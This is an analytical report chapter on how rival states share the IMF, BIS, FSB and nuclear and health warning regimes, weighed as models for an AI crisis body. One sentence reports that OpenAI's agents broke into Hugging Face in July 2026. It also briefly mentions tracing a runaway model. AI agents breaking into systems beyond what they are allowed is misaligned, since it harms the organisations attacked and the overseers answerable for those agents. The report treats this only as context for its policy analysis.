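The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Fund's founding treaty at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The treaty, now in print as the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (2011), gave countries at the conference until 31 December 1945 to join as original members. It assigned each a *quota*, a financial stake in the Fund. The IMF lists the Soviet quota at $1,200 million, the third largest after those of the United States ($2,750 million) and Britain ($1,300 million). The Soviet Union let the deadline pass and never joined.

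Membership would have given the Soviet Union a large vote and access to loans. It would also have exposed the size of Soviet gold reserves, which were a state secret. The Fund's original agreement, reprinted in US Statutes at Large (1945), required each member to pay part of its quota in gold. The minimum was a quarter of the quota or a tenth of the country's official gold and dollar holdings, whichever was smaller. A quarter of the Soviet quota was $300 million, so a smaller payment would have let other members estimate how much gold Moscow held. Whatever it paid, the government would also have had to supply figures for its gold and dollar holdings.

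Moscow probably had reasons besides secrecy for staying out of the Fund. It had hoped for a large American loan that never came, and it distrusted an institution in which Washington had the most votes. In 1947 a Soviet delegate told the UN General Assembly that the Fund and the World Bank were branches of Wall Street.

China's Nationalist government joined the Fund as a founding member with a quota of $550 million, and it kept the seat after it fled to Taiwan in 1949. On 17 April 1980 the Executive Board, which runs the Fund's daily business, decided that the People's Republic now represented China. Beijing took over an existing membership, so the Fund did not have to admit a new country. Beijing gained its own seat on the Board, its quota more than doubled within the year, and it borrowed from the Fund in 1981. In exchange it had to supply regular economic statistics, having published very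 few for two decades.

Russia joined the IMF on 1 June 1992, five months after the Soviet Union collapsed. It too received its own seat on the Board, and in August it got a first loan of about $1 billion. As a member, it had to report the size of its gold reserves, information Moscow had kept secret in the 1940s.

Article VIII of the treaty requires every member to disclose economic information, including its gold and foreign-currency reserves, trade, balance of payments, national income, prices and exchange controls. Members need not give details that would expose the affairs of particular people or companies, which probably makes the duty easier for rivals to accept. Members can still report false figures. In 1999, after an audit, the Fund concluded that Russia's central bank had overstated its reserves by about $1 billion in 1996, with the help of an offshore company.

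A country applying today needs the approval of the Board of Governors, where each member has one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head. Its terms of membership must follow principles consistent with those for existing members. The Articles set no special majority for admission, so the United States could not keep a rival out with its vote alone. Membership is therefore close to inclusive, although existing members still vote on each applicant.

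### How the votes work

A member's quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its voting power. It also sets the member's share when the Fund issues *special drawing rights* (SDRs), a reserve asset that also serves as the Fund's unit of account. One SDR was worth about $1.36 in February 2026.

Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota. The basic votes of all members together make up 5.502 per cent of the total:

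votes of a member = (5.502% of all votes ÷ number of members) + (quota in SDRs ÷ 100,000)

The IMF's 191 members hold about 5.04 million votes in total, including roughly 1,450 basic votes each. Russia's quota of SDR 12.9 billion gives it about 129,000 more, for about 2.6 per cent of the total. Basic votes matter much more to small states. In the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), Montenegro had 2,069 votes, about 1,460 of them basic.

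The United States held 16.49 per cent of the votes in the Fund in September 2026, Japan 6.14 per cent and China 6.08 per cent, according to *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), a commentary that the Hong Kong news site HK01 republished. The figures look right, since the Fund's own table for April 2017 shows nearly the same shares.

The United States holds 16.49 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, so it can block any decision that needs 85 per cent. No other member can do this alone, because blocking takes more than 15 per cent and none of the others has even half that. China and Russia together hold about 8.7 per cent, so they would need allies with more than 6.3 per cent. Germany, France and the United Kingdom would also fall short, with 13.37 per cent between them.

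| Decision | Majority needed | What it takes to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | More than half of the votes cast | Half of the votes cast |
| Suspending a member's voting rights | 70% of all votes | More than 30% |
| Changing quotas or issuing new SDRs | 85% of all votes | More than 15% |
| Expelling a member | 85% of all votes, from a majority of governors | More than 15%, or half of the governors |
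| Amending most of the treaty | 85% of all votes, from three-fifths of members | More than 15%, or over two-fifths of members |

The Fund's Articles require only a majority of the votes cast for any decision they don't list as an exception. Ordinary lending is not an exception, so the American veto does not cover it. People often overstate the veto. For example, Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, writes that votes on substantive issues need 85 per cent.

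Requiring a larger majority for quota changes than for loans makes sense. A quota change alters every member's stake and voting power for years, so members want protection against it. A loan affects them much less, because the borrower is supposed to repay it. If loans also needed 85 per cent of the vote, a small minority could block a loan to a country whose currency was collapsing.

The Executive Board makes the lending decisions. It has 25 directors and usually meets several times a week, according to the IMF. Some directors represent a group of countries, but the United States, China and Russia each have their own. Directors usually decide by consensus rather than by formal vote. The majority rule still matters because a director who would lose a vote has little to gain from holding out.

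### Lending to Ukraine against Russia's interests

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 9 March the Board approved a $1.4 billion emergency loan to Ukraine, and in October it approved another of $1.3 billion. The Fund's rules did not allow a full lending programme for a country facing so much uncertainty. In March 2023 the Board changed those rules, and two weeks later it approved a programme of about $15.5 billion.

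The IMF (2026) replaced this programme on 26 February 2026 with a four-year loan of $8.1 billion and released $1.5 billion immediately. In July the Board completed its first review of the loan and approved a further $690 million, according to Interfax's *IMF approves disbursement of new $690 mln tranche to Ukraine* (2026). The loan makes up only about 6 per cent of a $136.5 billion international support package, but its influence is probably larger than its share, since the Fund expected it to help anchor the whole package (Gulf Today, 2026).

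Russia remained a member throughout, and its director could speak and vote on every one of these loans. He held 2.6 per cent of the votes, too few to block them even with China's support. The Fund does not generally disclose directors' positions, so it is unclear whether Russia forced a vote or let the loans through without one. In either case, Russia had no means of blocking help to a country it was attacking, which is the relevant point for a crisis body.

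The loans do not show that the Fund could act as easily against the United States, which backed the early ones. The Fund also has much more to lose from a quarrel with the United States, its largest shareholder. A loan that the American director openly opposed would be a harder test, even though the United States could not block it with its vote alone.

The Fund does much worse when it needs everyone to agree. Its ministerial committee, which advises the governors, tries to issue a joint statement after each meeting. In April 2026 it failed for the eighth time, by the count of Bretton Woods Project (2026), and its Saudi chair published his own statement. The Board still kept lending to Ukraine, because it can approve a loan without Russia and the West agreeing on how to describe the war.

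### How fast the money moves

The IMF approved its first wartime loan to Ukraine 13 days after Russia's 2022 invasion. South Korea waited about as long during the Asian financial crisis. It asked for help on 21 November 1997, and the IMF's Board approved about $21 billion on 4 December. In 2020 the Kyrgyz Republic received the first emergency loan of the COVID-19 pandemic, 15 days after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic.

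Full programmes usually take longer. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 25/399* (2025), staff held talks with Ukraine on its latest loan from 17 to 21 November 2025 and then reached a preliminary agreement. The Board approved the loan 97 days after the talks ended. Before approval, Ukraine had to carry out some of the promised reforms, and donors had to give assurances that they would cover the rest of its needs.

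The emergency loans to Ukraine came as single payments without a long programme of reforms, but they were also small. The March 2022 loan equalled 50 per cent of Ukraine's quota, compared with 295 per cent for the 2026 programme. The Fund could also act quickly because it was already lending to Ukraine before the invasion and its staff knew the country's accounts. This is fairly good evidence for a standing body, although a 13-day response would be far too slow for most AI emergencies.

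### Why Russia has kept its seat

The Articles allow the Fund to punish a member in three steps. If a member breaks a treaty obligation, the Fund may declare it ineligible to borrow. If the member persists after a reasonable period, members with 70 per cent of the votes may suspend its voting rights. An amendment added this second step in 1992. After another reasonable period, a majority of governors together holding 85 per cent of the votes may expel the member. The member must have a chance to answer the complaint orally and in writing.

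War alone does not start this process, because the treaty does not oblige members to keep the peace. Its obligations concern exchange rates, payments, loan repayment and economic data, and a government that invades its neighbour can still meet all of them.

The Fund has rarely suspended or expelled a member. It suspended Zimbabwe's voting rights in 2003 over unpaid debts and restored them in 2010. The only member it has expelled is Czechoslovakia, in 1954, after the communist government refused to supply economic data. Russia repaid its loans from the Fund early, in 2005, so it has none to default on. It has published less economic data since it invaded Ukraine, and withholding information from the Fund seems the most likely way for it to break the rules. The Fund has not declared Russia in breach.

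Russia remains a member because the Fund's rules concern money, and changing them would need the support of 115 of the 191 members as well as 85 per cent of the votes. Many governments that trade with both sides would probably refuse. If Russia had broken the existing rules, it would not have enough votes to block its own expulsion, even with China's help.

A drawback of this protection is that rival states also receive the Fund's resources. In August 2021 the Fund issued about $650 billion of SDRs to all members in proportion to their quotas. Russia received about $17 billion of them, six months before it invaded Ukraine. It needs another member's cooperation to exchange its SDRs for dollars or euros, which sanctions have made difficult. The BIS, by contrast, cut off Russia's central bank in 2022.

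A member can leave the Fund much more easily than it can be expelled. Its withdrawal takes effect on the day the Fund receives written notice. Poland left in 1950 and Cuba in 1964. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted leaving their AI board to put a country at a disadvantage, but the Fund keeps members mainly through the value of its loans and votes.

### The dispute over China's share

China's main complaint is that it has too few votes for the size of its economy. HK01 puts China at about 16.9 per cent of world output in 2025 and its economy at 4.6 times Japan's, yet China has slightly fewer votes than Japan. The American economy is about 1.5 times as large as China's, but the United States has 2.7 times as many votes.

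The Fund's own calculations seem to support the complaint. *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that China's share of the World Bank is about 6 per cent, less than half the share the Fund's economic formula would give it. China's share of the Fund is almost the same, so the gap there is probably similar.

Quota reform has been slow. In 2010 the governors approved a package that doubled total quotas to SDR 477 billion and gave large emerging economies a bigger share. It took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress delayed it for years. In December 2023 the Fund agreed to raise every quota by 50 per cent without changing members' shares, according to Caixin Global (2025). Congress had still not approved that increase in October 2026. Reuters reporter David Lawder notes that the 2023 deal included a pledge to devise a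 new formula that would give China, India and Brazil more votes.

China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for a quicker review of the Fund's quotas and described reform as critical to its legitimacy (People's Bank of China, *Governor Pan Gongsheng Attended the 52nd Meeting*, 2025). In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect that members will see the next review, due to end in 2028, as illegitimate if it leaves the quota formula and vote shares unchanged.

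American officials do not claim that the present shares accurately reflect the world economy. The US Treasury agreed in April 2026 that shares should reflect members' relative positions, but insisted that any realignment be based on a new formula and that future reviews be based on a need for more money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said in October that the Fund already had enough resources, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. Western officials also argue that members have not agreed on a new distribution and that China is not transparent enough.

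A better argument for giving China a smaller share of the Fund than of world output is that the Fund needs money a country in crisis can spend. China's limits on moving capital make its currency less useful for this than the dollar. The present formula also gives output only half the weight, with the rest going to economic openness, reserves and exposure to outside shocks. These reasons could justify a somewhat smaller share for China, but hardly one less than half as large as its share of output.

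The veto may matter more to Washington than the formula does. If China's voting share doubled to 12.16 per cent and every other member gave up votes in proportion, the United States would fall to 15.42 per cent and just keep its veto. If China instead received 16.9 per cent, in line with its output, it would gain a veto, and the United States would fall to about 14.6 per cent and lose its own. Nordquist and Christoph identify American and Japanese reluctance to enlarge China's role as a leading obstacle to reform, and this arithmetic helps explain that reluctance.

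China has responded by staying in the Fund and building alternatives. HK01 cites the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which has a Chinese head, and the New Development Bank in Shanghai, which has approved nearly $43 billion of project finance. The Fund has kept lending, but the dispute gives China less reason to rely on it.

### Membership is not the same as influence

Much of the power in the Fund lies outside the voting rules. The Board works largely from papers that the management and staff write, so the choice of managers matters. By custom a European leads the Fund and an American holds the second post. A Chinese official has held one of the other deputy posts since 2011. In October 2026 the managing director proposed Chinese Vice Finance Minister Liao Min for that post, according to Global Times' *IMF proposes Chinese Vice Finance Minister Liao Min as deputy managing director*.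 The post carries real influence, since Liao's predecessor oversaw the Fund's work with about 90 countries, but a deputy cannot approve a loan.

The United States also influences the Fund in ways that don't require an 85 per cent vote. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) describes how the Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from Washington. The Fund's second-highest official, Daniel Katz, was previously Bessent's chief of staff. The Fund also reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised American tariffs.

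Russia has a seat and a director but seems to have little influence. In September 2024 the Fund planned its first regular review of the Russian economy since the invasion of Ukraine, then postponed it after several European governments objected. The Fund is supposed to conduct these reviews for every member.

China and the United States both still try to turn the Fund's scrutiny on each other, so both evidently think its judgements are worth influencing. Jennings reports in *China presses IMF for quota reform, better surveillance of advanced economies* that in April 2026 Pan urged the Fund to oppose protectionism, and China pressed for closer monitoring of advanced economies. In his October statement, Bessent asked for more work on "non-market policies", without naming China in that passage.

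The unequal votes are probably one reason the United States has stayed. President Trump withdrew the country from 66 international bodies early in his second term but kept it in the Fund, and GZERO Media argues that the weighted votes make the Fund an attractive way for the United States to exert influence. Giving every country an equal vote would remove the veto that China resents, but it would give the United States a reason to leave.

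## The Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board

China and Russia also belong to the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but on different terms from the IMF's. The BIS is a bank owned by central banks, and it decides which ones to invite as shareholders. It cut off Russia's central bank two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. The FSB works by consensus and can only make recommendations. In the 2008 crisis, the emergency dollars came from the US Federal Reserve rather than from either body, and the Fed chose the recipients and left out China. In 2026 the FSB began to collect and share information about a frontier AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, but this was monitoring, not crisis response.

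### A bank that invites its owners

The central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan founded the BIS in Basel, Switzerland, in 1930, together with a group of American banks. Its first job was to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, had wanted something more lasting, and in 1925 he imagined a "Club" of central banks, "small at first, larger in the future", according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Bank for International Settlements*. Reparations collapsed within about two years, but the central bankers kept meeting. BIS (2000) counted 49 voting central banks in June 2000, and the bank now has 63.

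The BIS has many members, but a central bank can join only by invitation. Under the statutes in BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), the Board of Directors decides which countries may buy new shares. It needs a two-thirds majority, and most of the governors of six founding central banks must also agree. These are the central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, so any three of their governors can block an invitation. Japan gave up its founding rights after the Second World War. The Board must consider the value of including as many central banks as possible that contribute substantially to monetary cooperation, but it decides which ones qualify.

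Shareholders vote at a General Meeting in proportion to the shares issued in their country. The six founders have a right to at least 55 per cent of any new shares, which leaves at most 45 per cent for the other 57 members if the founders claim it. Votes at the General Meeting matter less than votes in the IMF, because the meeting mostly approves the accounts, the dividend and the auditors.

The BIS Board of Directors has more power. The central bank governors of the six founding members sit on it permanently and jointly appoint a seventh director. The Board then elects up to 11 other governors for terms of about three years. Each director has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, so on ordinary business a Chinese director's vote counts as much as the Federal Reserve chair's. Unlike the Federal Reserve chair, however, the Chinese governor must be re-elected to stay on the Board.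 Zhou Xiaochuan, then head of the People's Bank of China, became the first Chinese director in 2006.

The founders have given up some control. Until 2019 they could fill 12 of the 21 seats on the BIS Board, and they now fill 7 of 18. According to the BIS, shareholders approved the change in November 2016, but it also needed the consent of six European governments and took effect only in January 2019. China had no part in the governments' approval.

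The BIS takes deposits from central banks, buys and sells gold and currencies for them, and makes them short-term secured loans. It may not lend to governments or open current accounts for them. Government ministers and officials may not sit on its Board unless they are also central bank governors. These rules keep the BIS at some distance from foreign ministries, which probably makes it easier for rival states to use it.

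Another rule gives each central bank a limited veto. Before the BIS trades in a country's market or currency, it must give that country's central bank a chance to object, and an objection stops the trade. The People's Bank of China could block an operation in yuan, for example, but not a loan in euros to the Bank of Mexico. An AI body could adopt a similar rule that lets a government block action on data centres in its territory but not a warning between two other members.

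Central bank governors also meet privately in Basel about every two months. Confidentiality matters because a governor's public remark can cause the event it describes. If a governor said publicly that a large bank was running short of cash, depositors might withdraw the rest that day. In private, the governor can ask whether banks in other countries have the same problem. But outsiders cannot check whether the governors passed on a warning or acted on it. Most of the evidence that these meetings help comes from people who attend them.

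### The Czechoslovak gold and the war

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, under German pressure, Czechoslovakia's central bank ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The Bank of England held this gold in London in the BIS's name. The BIS carried out the order on 20 March, and the Bank of England changed its books to match. A second order, for gold that the Czechoslovaks held directly at the Bank of England, failed because Britain had blocked their accounts.

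The BIS's defence was that the right officials had signed the order and that a neutral bank should not judge its members' politics. This is a weak defence, because everyone in Basel knew who controlled Prague, and following the normal procedure meant helping the invader. The bank could have held the transfer for a few weeks while it established whether the officials had signed freely, without taking sides between Germany and Britain. A crisis body with rival members would need a similar power to delay acting on a message, since a message can come through the proper channel and still be false or forced.

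During the Second World War, the central banks of both sides kept their shares, but the Board stopped meeting. An American, Thomas McKittrick, ran the bank from 1940 with a reduced staff. The Reichsbank kept paying interest, partly in gold, on money the BIS had invested in Germany before the war. Investigators later found that about 3.7 tonnes of this gold had come from looted reserves, and the BIS gave it up in 1948.

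The BIS's charter protected its property from seizure in peace and war, which probably helped it survive. But an AI crisis body that only survived a conflict, keeping its members but holding no meetings, would be of little use in the emergency the conflict caused.

The bank's wartime record nearly led to its closure. In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference recommended closing the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". According to Corporate Finance Institute's *What is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS)?*, the British delegation opposed the plan, the new British and American governments halted it in 1945, and it was reversed in 1948. By then European countries were short of dollars and needed the bank to settle payments between them. The bank is also hard to close, because its present statutes require three-quarters of the votes at a General Meeting.

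### China and Russia join, and Russia loses access

In September 1996 the BIS Board invited the central banks of Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea to buy shares. The People's Bank of China had done business with the BIS since the 1980s, but the Soviet Union had never belonged to it.

The Russian case is poor evidence that a club will admit a rival, because relations between Moscow and the West were unusually good at the time. The Chinese case is better evidence, because the BIS invited China only six months after the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in response to Chinese missile tests. In May 1998 the BIS agreed with the Chinese government to open an office in Hong Kong.

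Membership protected Russia much less in the BIS than in the IMF, where it kept its seat and votes. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to all BIS services, meetings and other activities. The bank said it would not be a way around sanctions.

Unlike the IMF's treaty, the BIS statutes contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, but they let the Board decide what business the bank does. The BIS could therefore stop serving Russia without taking away its shares, and Russia remains a shareholder.

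The quick suspension removed a channel of communication when it might have been needed. In the same weeks, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, and Russian banks faced a possible panic. If one had failed and caused losses abroad, Russia's central bank governor could not have raised it with the other governors in Basel. Losing this channel was probably tolerable in finance, because Russia's banks were small by world standards. A similar suspension of China from an AI body would exclude one of the two countries that produce most frontier models.

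The threat of suspension also affects members that still have access. Russia had no practical way to appeal to a vote of the whole membership, and other governments could see that their own access depended on the Board. A government that expects to lose access in a serious dispute has less reason to share its secrets beforehand.

### The withdrawal from mBridge

Sanctions also complicated mBridge, a joint project with China. This experimental system lets banks in different countries pay each other in digital money issued by central banks. A Thai company paying a supplier in Dubai normally has to go through a chain of banks, often converting its money into dollars along the way. On mBridge, the Thai and Emirati banks can exchange digital baht and dirhams directly, in seconds, with no American bank involved.

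The BIS developed the system from 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024, when the system was ready for simple real transactions. By then, central banks on different sides of a rivalry had written rules and software together, although the United States was not a partner.

A payment system that avoids the dollar can also help its users avoid American sanctions. In October 2024, President Vladimir Putin hosted the leaders of the BRICS countries in Kazan and promoted alternatives to Western payment networks. On 31 October, Agustín Carstens, then general manager of the BIS, announced that the bank was leaving mBridge. He said it was leaving because the partners could now run the system themselves, not because the project had failed or for political reasons. He also said that mBridge was not a BRICS payment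 system and that the BIS did not work with countries under sanctions.

Carstens's explanation may be true, since the BIS usually builds prototypes and hands them over. But the timing, nine days after the Kazan summit opened, strongly suggests that sanctions played some part. The central banks that stayed kept the system, so the BIS gave up its influence over a tool that China could go on developing. An AI body that built shared software for tracing a runaway model might face the same choice once one member found a military use for the software.

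### How the FSB works

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, a much smaller group that the G7 countries set up in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that their finance ministries, central banks and supervisors could discuss common weaknesses. The G7 later added a few other financial centres, including Hong Kong and Singapore, but not mainland China or Russia. The 2008 crisis made this membership look too narrow. In 2009 the forum admitted the remaining G20 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Brazil, and the G20 turned it into the FSB.

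The FSB now brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and standard-setters (FSB, 2026). It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. The BIS hosts its secretariat in Basel.

The Financial Stability Board's main decision-making body is the Plenary, where each member country has one to three seats, depending partly on the size of its economy. China and the United States each have three. The number of seats matters less than it would in a vote, because the Plenary decides by consensus. Any member, including China or the United States, can block a proposal alone if it objects strongly enough.

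The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so its recommendations bind no one unless members put them into national law. Members promise to undergo peer reviews, so a country that ignores an agreed rule may face some embarrassment. This pressure works only partly, and in October 2025 the FSB (2025) reported that countries had still not fully carried out the G20's financial reforms, which left the system vulnerable to shocks.

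The FSB also depends on the cooperation of its largest members. In July 2025 it published a plan on climate risks but paused further policy work while the United States was retreating from the subject, according to a report carried by 106.5 The Buzz, a radio station. The FSB kept its membership intact, but it did so by pausing work that one powerful member disliked. American officials could probably halt its work on AI in the same way if they preferred to keep frontier models a national matter.

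Russia still appears to be a formal member. In August 2026 the FSB said its members came from 24 countries and jurisdictions, the same number as before the invasion of Ukraine, and the list comes to 24 only if Russia is included. The charter lets the Plenary review whether members remain eligible. But the Plenary works by consensus, so Russia could in principle object to its own removal, whereas it could not block its removal from the IMF. Formal membership may mean little, however. FSB meetings are closed, so it is unclear how far Russian officials still take part, and the BIS, which hosts the FSB's secretariat, has barred Russia's central bank from BIS meetings.

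### Who received dollars in 2008

When credit markets froze in 2008, banks outside the United States urgently needed dollars. Many had borrowed dollars for a few weeks at a time to buy American assets that they could not quickly sell. Their own central banks could create euros or won, but not dollars, so the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks through *swap lines*, in which one central bank lends its currency to another and holds the other's currency as security.

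For example, the Federal Reserve offered the Bank of Korea a line of up to $30 billion on 29 October 2008. Suppose the Bank of Korea drew $4 billion for 84 days, at an exchange rate of 1,400 won to the dollar and an interest rate of 1 per cent a year.

1. The Bank of Korea credits the Federal Reserve with 5.6 trillion won ($4 billion × 1,400), and the Federal Reserve credits the Bank of Korea with $4 billion.
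2. The Bank of Korea lends the dollars to Korean banks, which use them to repay their foreign lenders.
3. After 84 days, the Korean banks return the dollars to the Bank of Korea.
4. The Bank of Korea returns $4 billion to the Federal Reserve, plus about $9.3 million in interest, and gets back its 5.6 trillion won.

The last exchange uses the original rate, so the Federal Reserve would receive its full $4 billion even if the won had fallen to 1,540 to the dollar. It also takes no risk on any Korean bank, because only the Bank of Korea owes it money. But if the Bank of Korea refused to pay, the Federal Reserve would be left with won worth less than the dollars it had lent, so it would offer a line only to a central bank it trusted.

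The Federal Reserve opened swap lines to 14 central banks in 2007 and 2008. The first two went to the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007. Lines for Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and others followed in September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea received theirs at the end of October. The amount outstanding exceeded $580 billion in December 2008, over twice what the IMF could then lend.

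The Federal Reserve's own policy committee, not an international body, decided who qualified for these loans. Staff looked at how important each economy was and how well its government managed it. Iceland asked for a line as its banks were collapsing and did not get one.

China was outside the network too, but this probably did little harm at the time. It held almost $2 trillion in foreign reserves, and its capital controls kept its banks from relying heavily on short-term dollar borrowing. The People's Bank of China also cut interest rates on 8 October 2008, the same day as the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and four other central banks, though it did not join their public statement.

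The longer-term effects were larger. In 2013 the Federal Reserve made its swap lines permanent with the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. China began building its own network in December 2008 with a swap agreement with South Korea, and has since signed similar agreements with dozens of countries. There are now two partly overlapping systems of emergency funding, one centred on the United States and the other on China, and the two countries have no swap line with each other.

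The BIS meetings may have made the 2008 response easier, since the governors already knew one another. But the most valuable help did not go through this broad forum where rivals talk. The Federal Reserve kept control of that help because it created the dollars and would bear any loss. A government that controls a frontier model or the computers running it would have a similar reason to choose its partners in an AI emergency.

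### The FSB and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, including the software banks depend on. A bank could use it to find and repair a flaw in its payment system, unless a criminal used it to find the flaw first. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, told an audience in New York on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

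The FSB's representatives discussed the model the next day, during the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. According to Claims Journal, the FSB was gathering what its members knew about the risks so it could share this with its network of regulators and central banks. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, leads the FSB committee that watches for new risks. He said the aim was for everybody to be "working with the right information".

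Mythos had surprised the FSB. In a letter to the G20 that month, Bailey had named government bonds, asset prices and private credit as areas for closer watching, but not AI, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). By August, frontier AI was a central subject of his next letter.

| Date | What the FSB or its chair arranged | For whom |
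|---|---|---|
| April | A collection of members' information on Mythos | Regulators and central banks in the FSB's network |
| May | A planned briefing by Anthropic | Leading finance ministries and central banks in the FSB |
| June to October | Twelve recommended practices for the use of AI in finance | Financial institutions and the public |
| August | A letter on frontier AI and other financial risks | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, and the public |

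The May briefing could have been the most useful of these because it would have come directly from the developer. *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (Reuters, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Bailey had requested the briefing, which was to cover weaknesses in the financial system that Mythos had revealed. The article describes the plan, not what Anthropic eventually said. It also does not list the ministries, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials were included. The FSB's membership rules would have given Chinese officials a claim to attend, but the rules do not oblige a company to share details of unrepaired flaws with every attendee.

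Access to the model was a greater obstacle. In April, members outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage because so few of their institutions could use Mythos. Seers (2026) reported in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* that the US government closely controlled the model's release and at one point restricted it to US nationals. Sharing information among members did not remove the US government's advantage, because a regulator in Frankfurt or Jakarta could read the FSB's summary but could not use the model to test its own country's payment system.

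The FSB published the 28 August letter three days later, as the G20 ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey wrote that AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks and so weaken confidence across the financial system. He was especially concerned that many banks rely on the same few technology companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his advice that firms should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no surviving software.

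He also asked governments to support the safe release of models "on a global basis". The request goes beyond the FSB's usual work, because finance ministries and central banks do not normally decide when an AI company may release a model. The letter gave the FSB no new power over developers. The FSB said it was still considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

All of this was monitoring, in keeping with Macklem's statement in April that there was "no immediate crisis". The FSB collected information, arranged a briefing and published advice over several months. The accounts mention no duty officer, escalation threshold or agreed form for an urgent warning about an AI incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the FSB had no evident part in the response, though that breach was not a financial emergency.

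Monitoring can still shorten a later response. If a regulator in Brazil already knows which kinds of bank software Mythos can break into, she needs less explanation when an attack begins. The FSB's work also shows that a body with China as a member can put a frontier model on its agenda within days. It is weaker evidence that such a body can exchange the details members would need in an emergency, because the public record does not show how much detail members received.

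The FSB also finished its recommended practices for banks that use AI. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) describes the June draft as non-binding. The draft suggested human approval for risky actions, such as payments above a set size. The final version, published on 15 October, dropped an earlier suggestion that banks treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The FSB now warns that agents do not reason like people. Banks that follow these practices may cause fewer incidents, but the practices do not cover how governments should warn one another when incidents happen.

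Some of the more sensitive work may be moving to smaller groups. On 17 June, G7 leaders asked their group of financial cybersecurity experts to improve information sharing on frontier models. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, quotes the request alongside a call for cooperation through the FSB. The G7 includes neither China nor Russia. This arrangement resembles 2008, when governments discussed the crisis widely but gave the most valuable help within a smaller group. The resemblance may be superficial, because the G7 has not published what its experts exchange.

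There is a practical case for including China in the wider circle. The UK Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* (2026), the record of a July hearing, includes testimony that Chinese developers might be some months behind the leading American models, but not far behind. If so, a Chinese company could produce the next model with Mythos's abilities, and Western regulators would then be the ones asking for a briefing.

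Bailey has since asked for more than monitoring, calling in a November speech in Zurich for "better incident reporting, monitoring and follow up" on AI, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, explained part of the difficulty at a conference in London on 3 December. CNA's *Global watchdogs unclear on best toolkit to mitigate growing cyber risks* reports his view that governments treat cyber risk as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do. He expected national cybersecurity centres to play an important role. Central bankers can discuss a weak bank with their Chinese counterparts fairly freely, but in many countries the people who know most about a software flaw work for, or closely with, the intelligence services.

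## Nuclear and health alarm systems shared by rival states

Rival states have also promised to warn one another of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. All three accepted the International Health Regulations of 2005, although the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO), which administers them, in January 2026. Both systems have worked best when other countries were likely to find out anyway. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe measured a radioactive release, but no government admitted to it. In 2019 the WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a notice on a Wuhan website before China reported them.

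### The duty to report a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September. Its text required the consent of only three states, so it entered into force on 27 October.

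The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets several conditions for the duty to warn. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant or the transport of nuclear waste. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The Convention sets no radiation level for this last condition, so the government responsible for the accident is the first to judge whether it is met.

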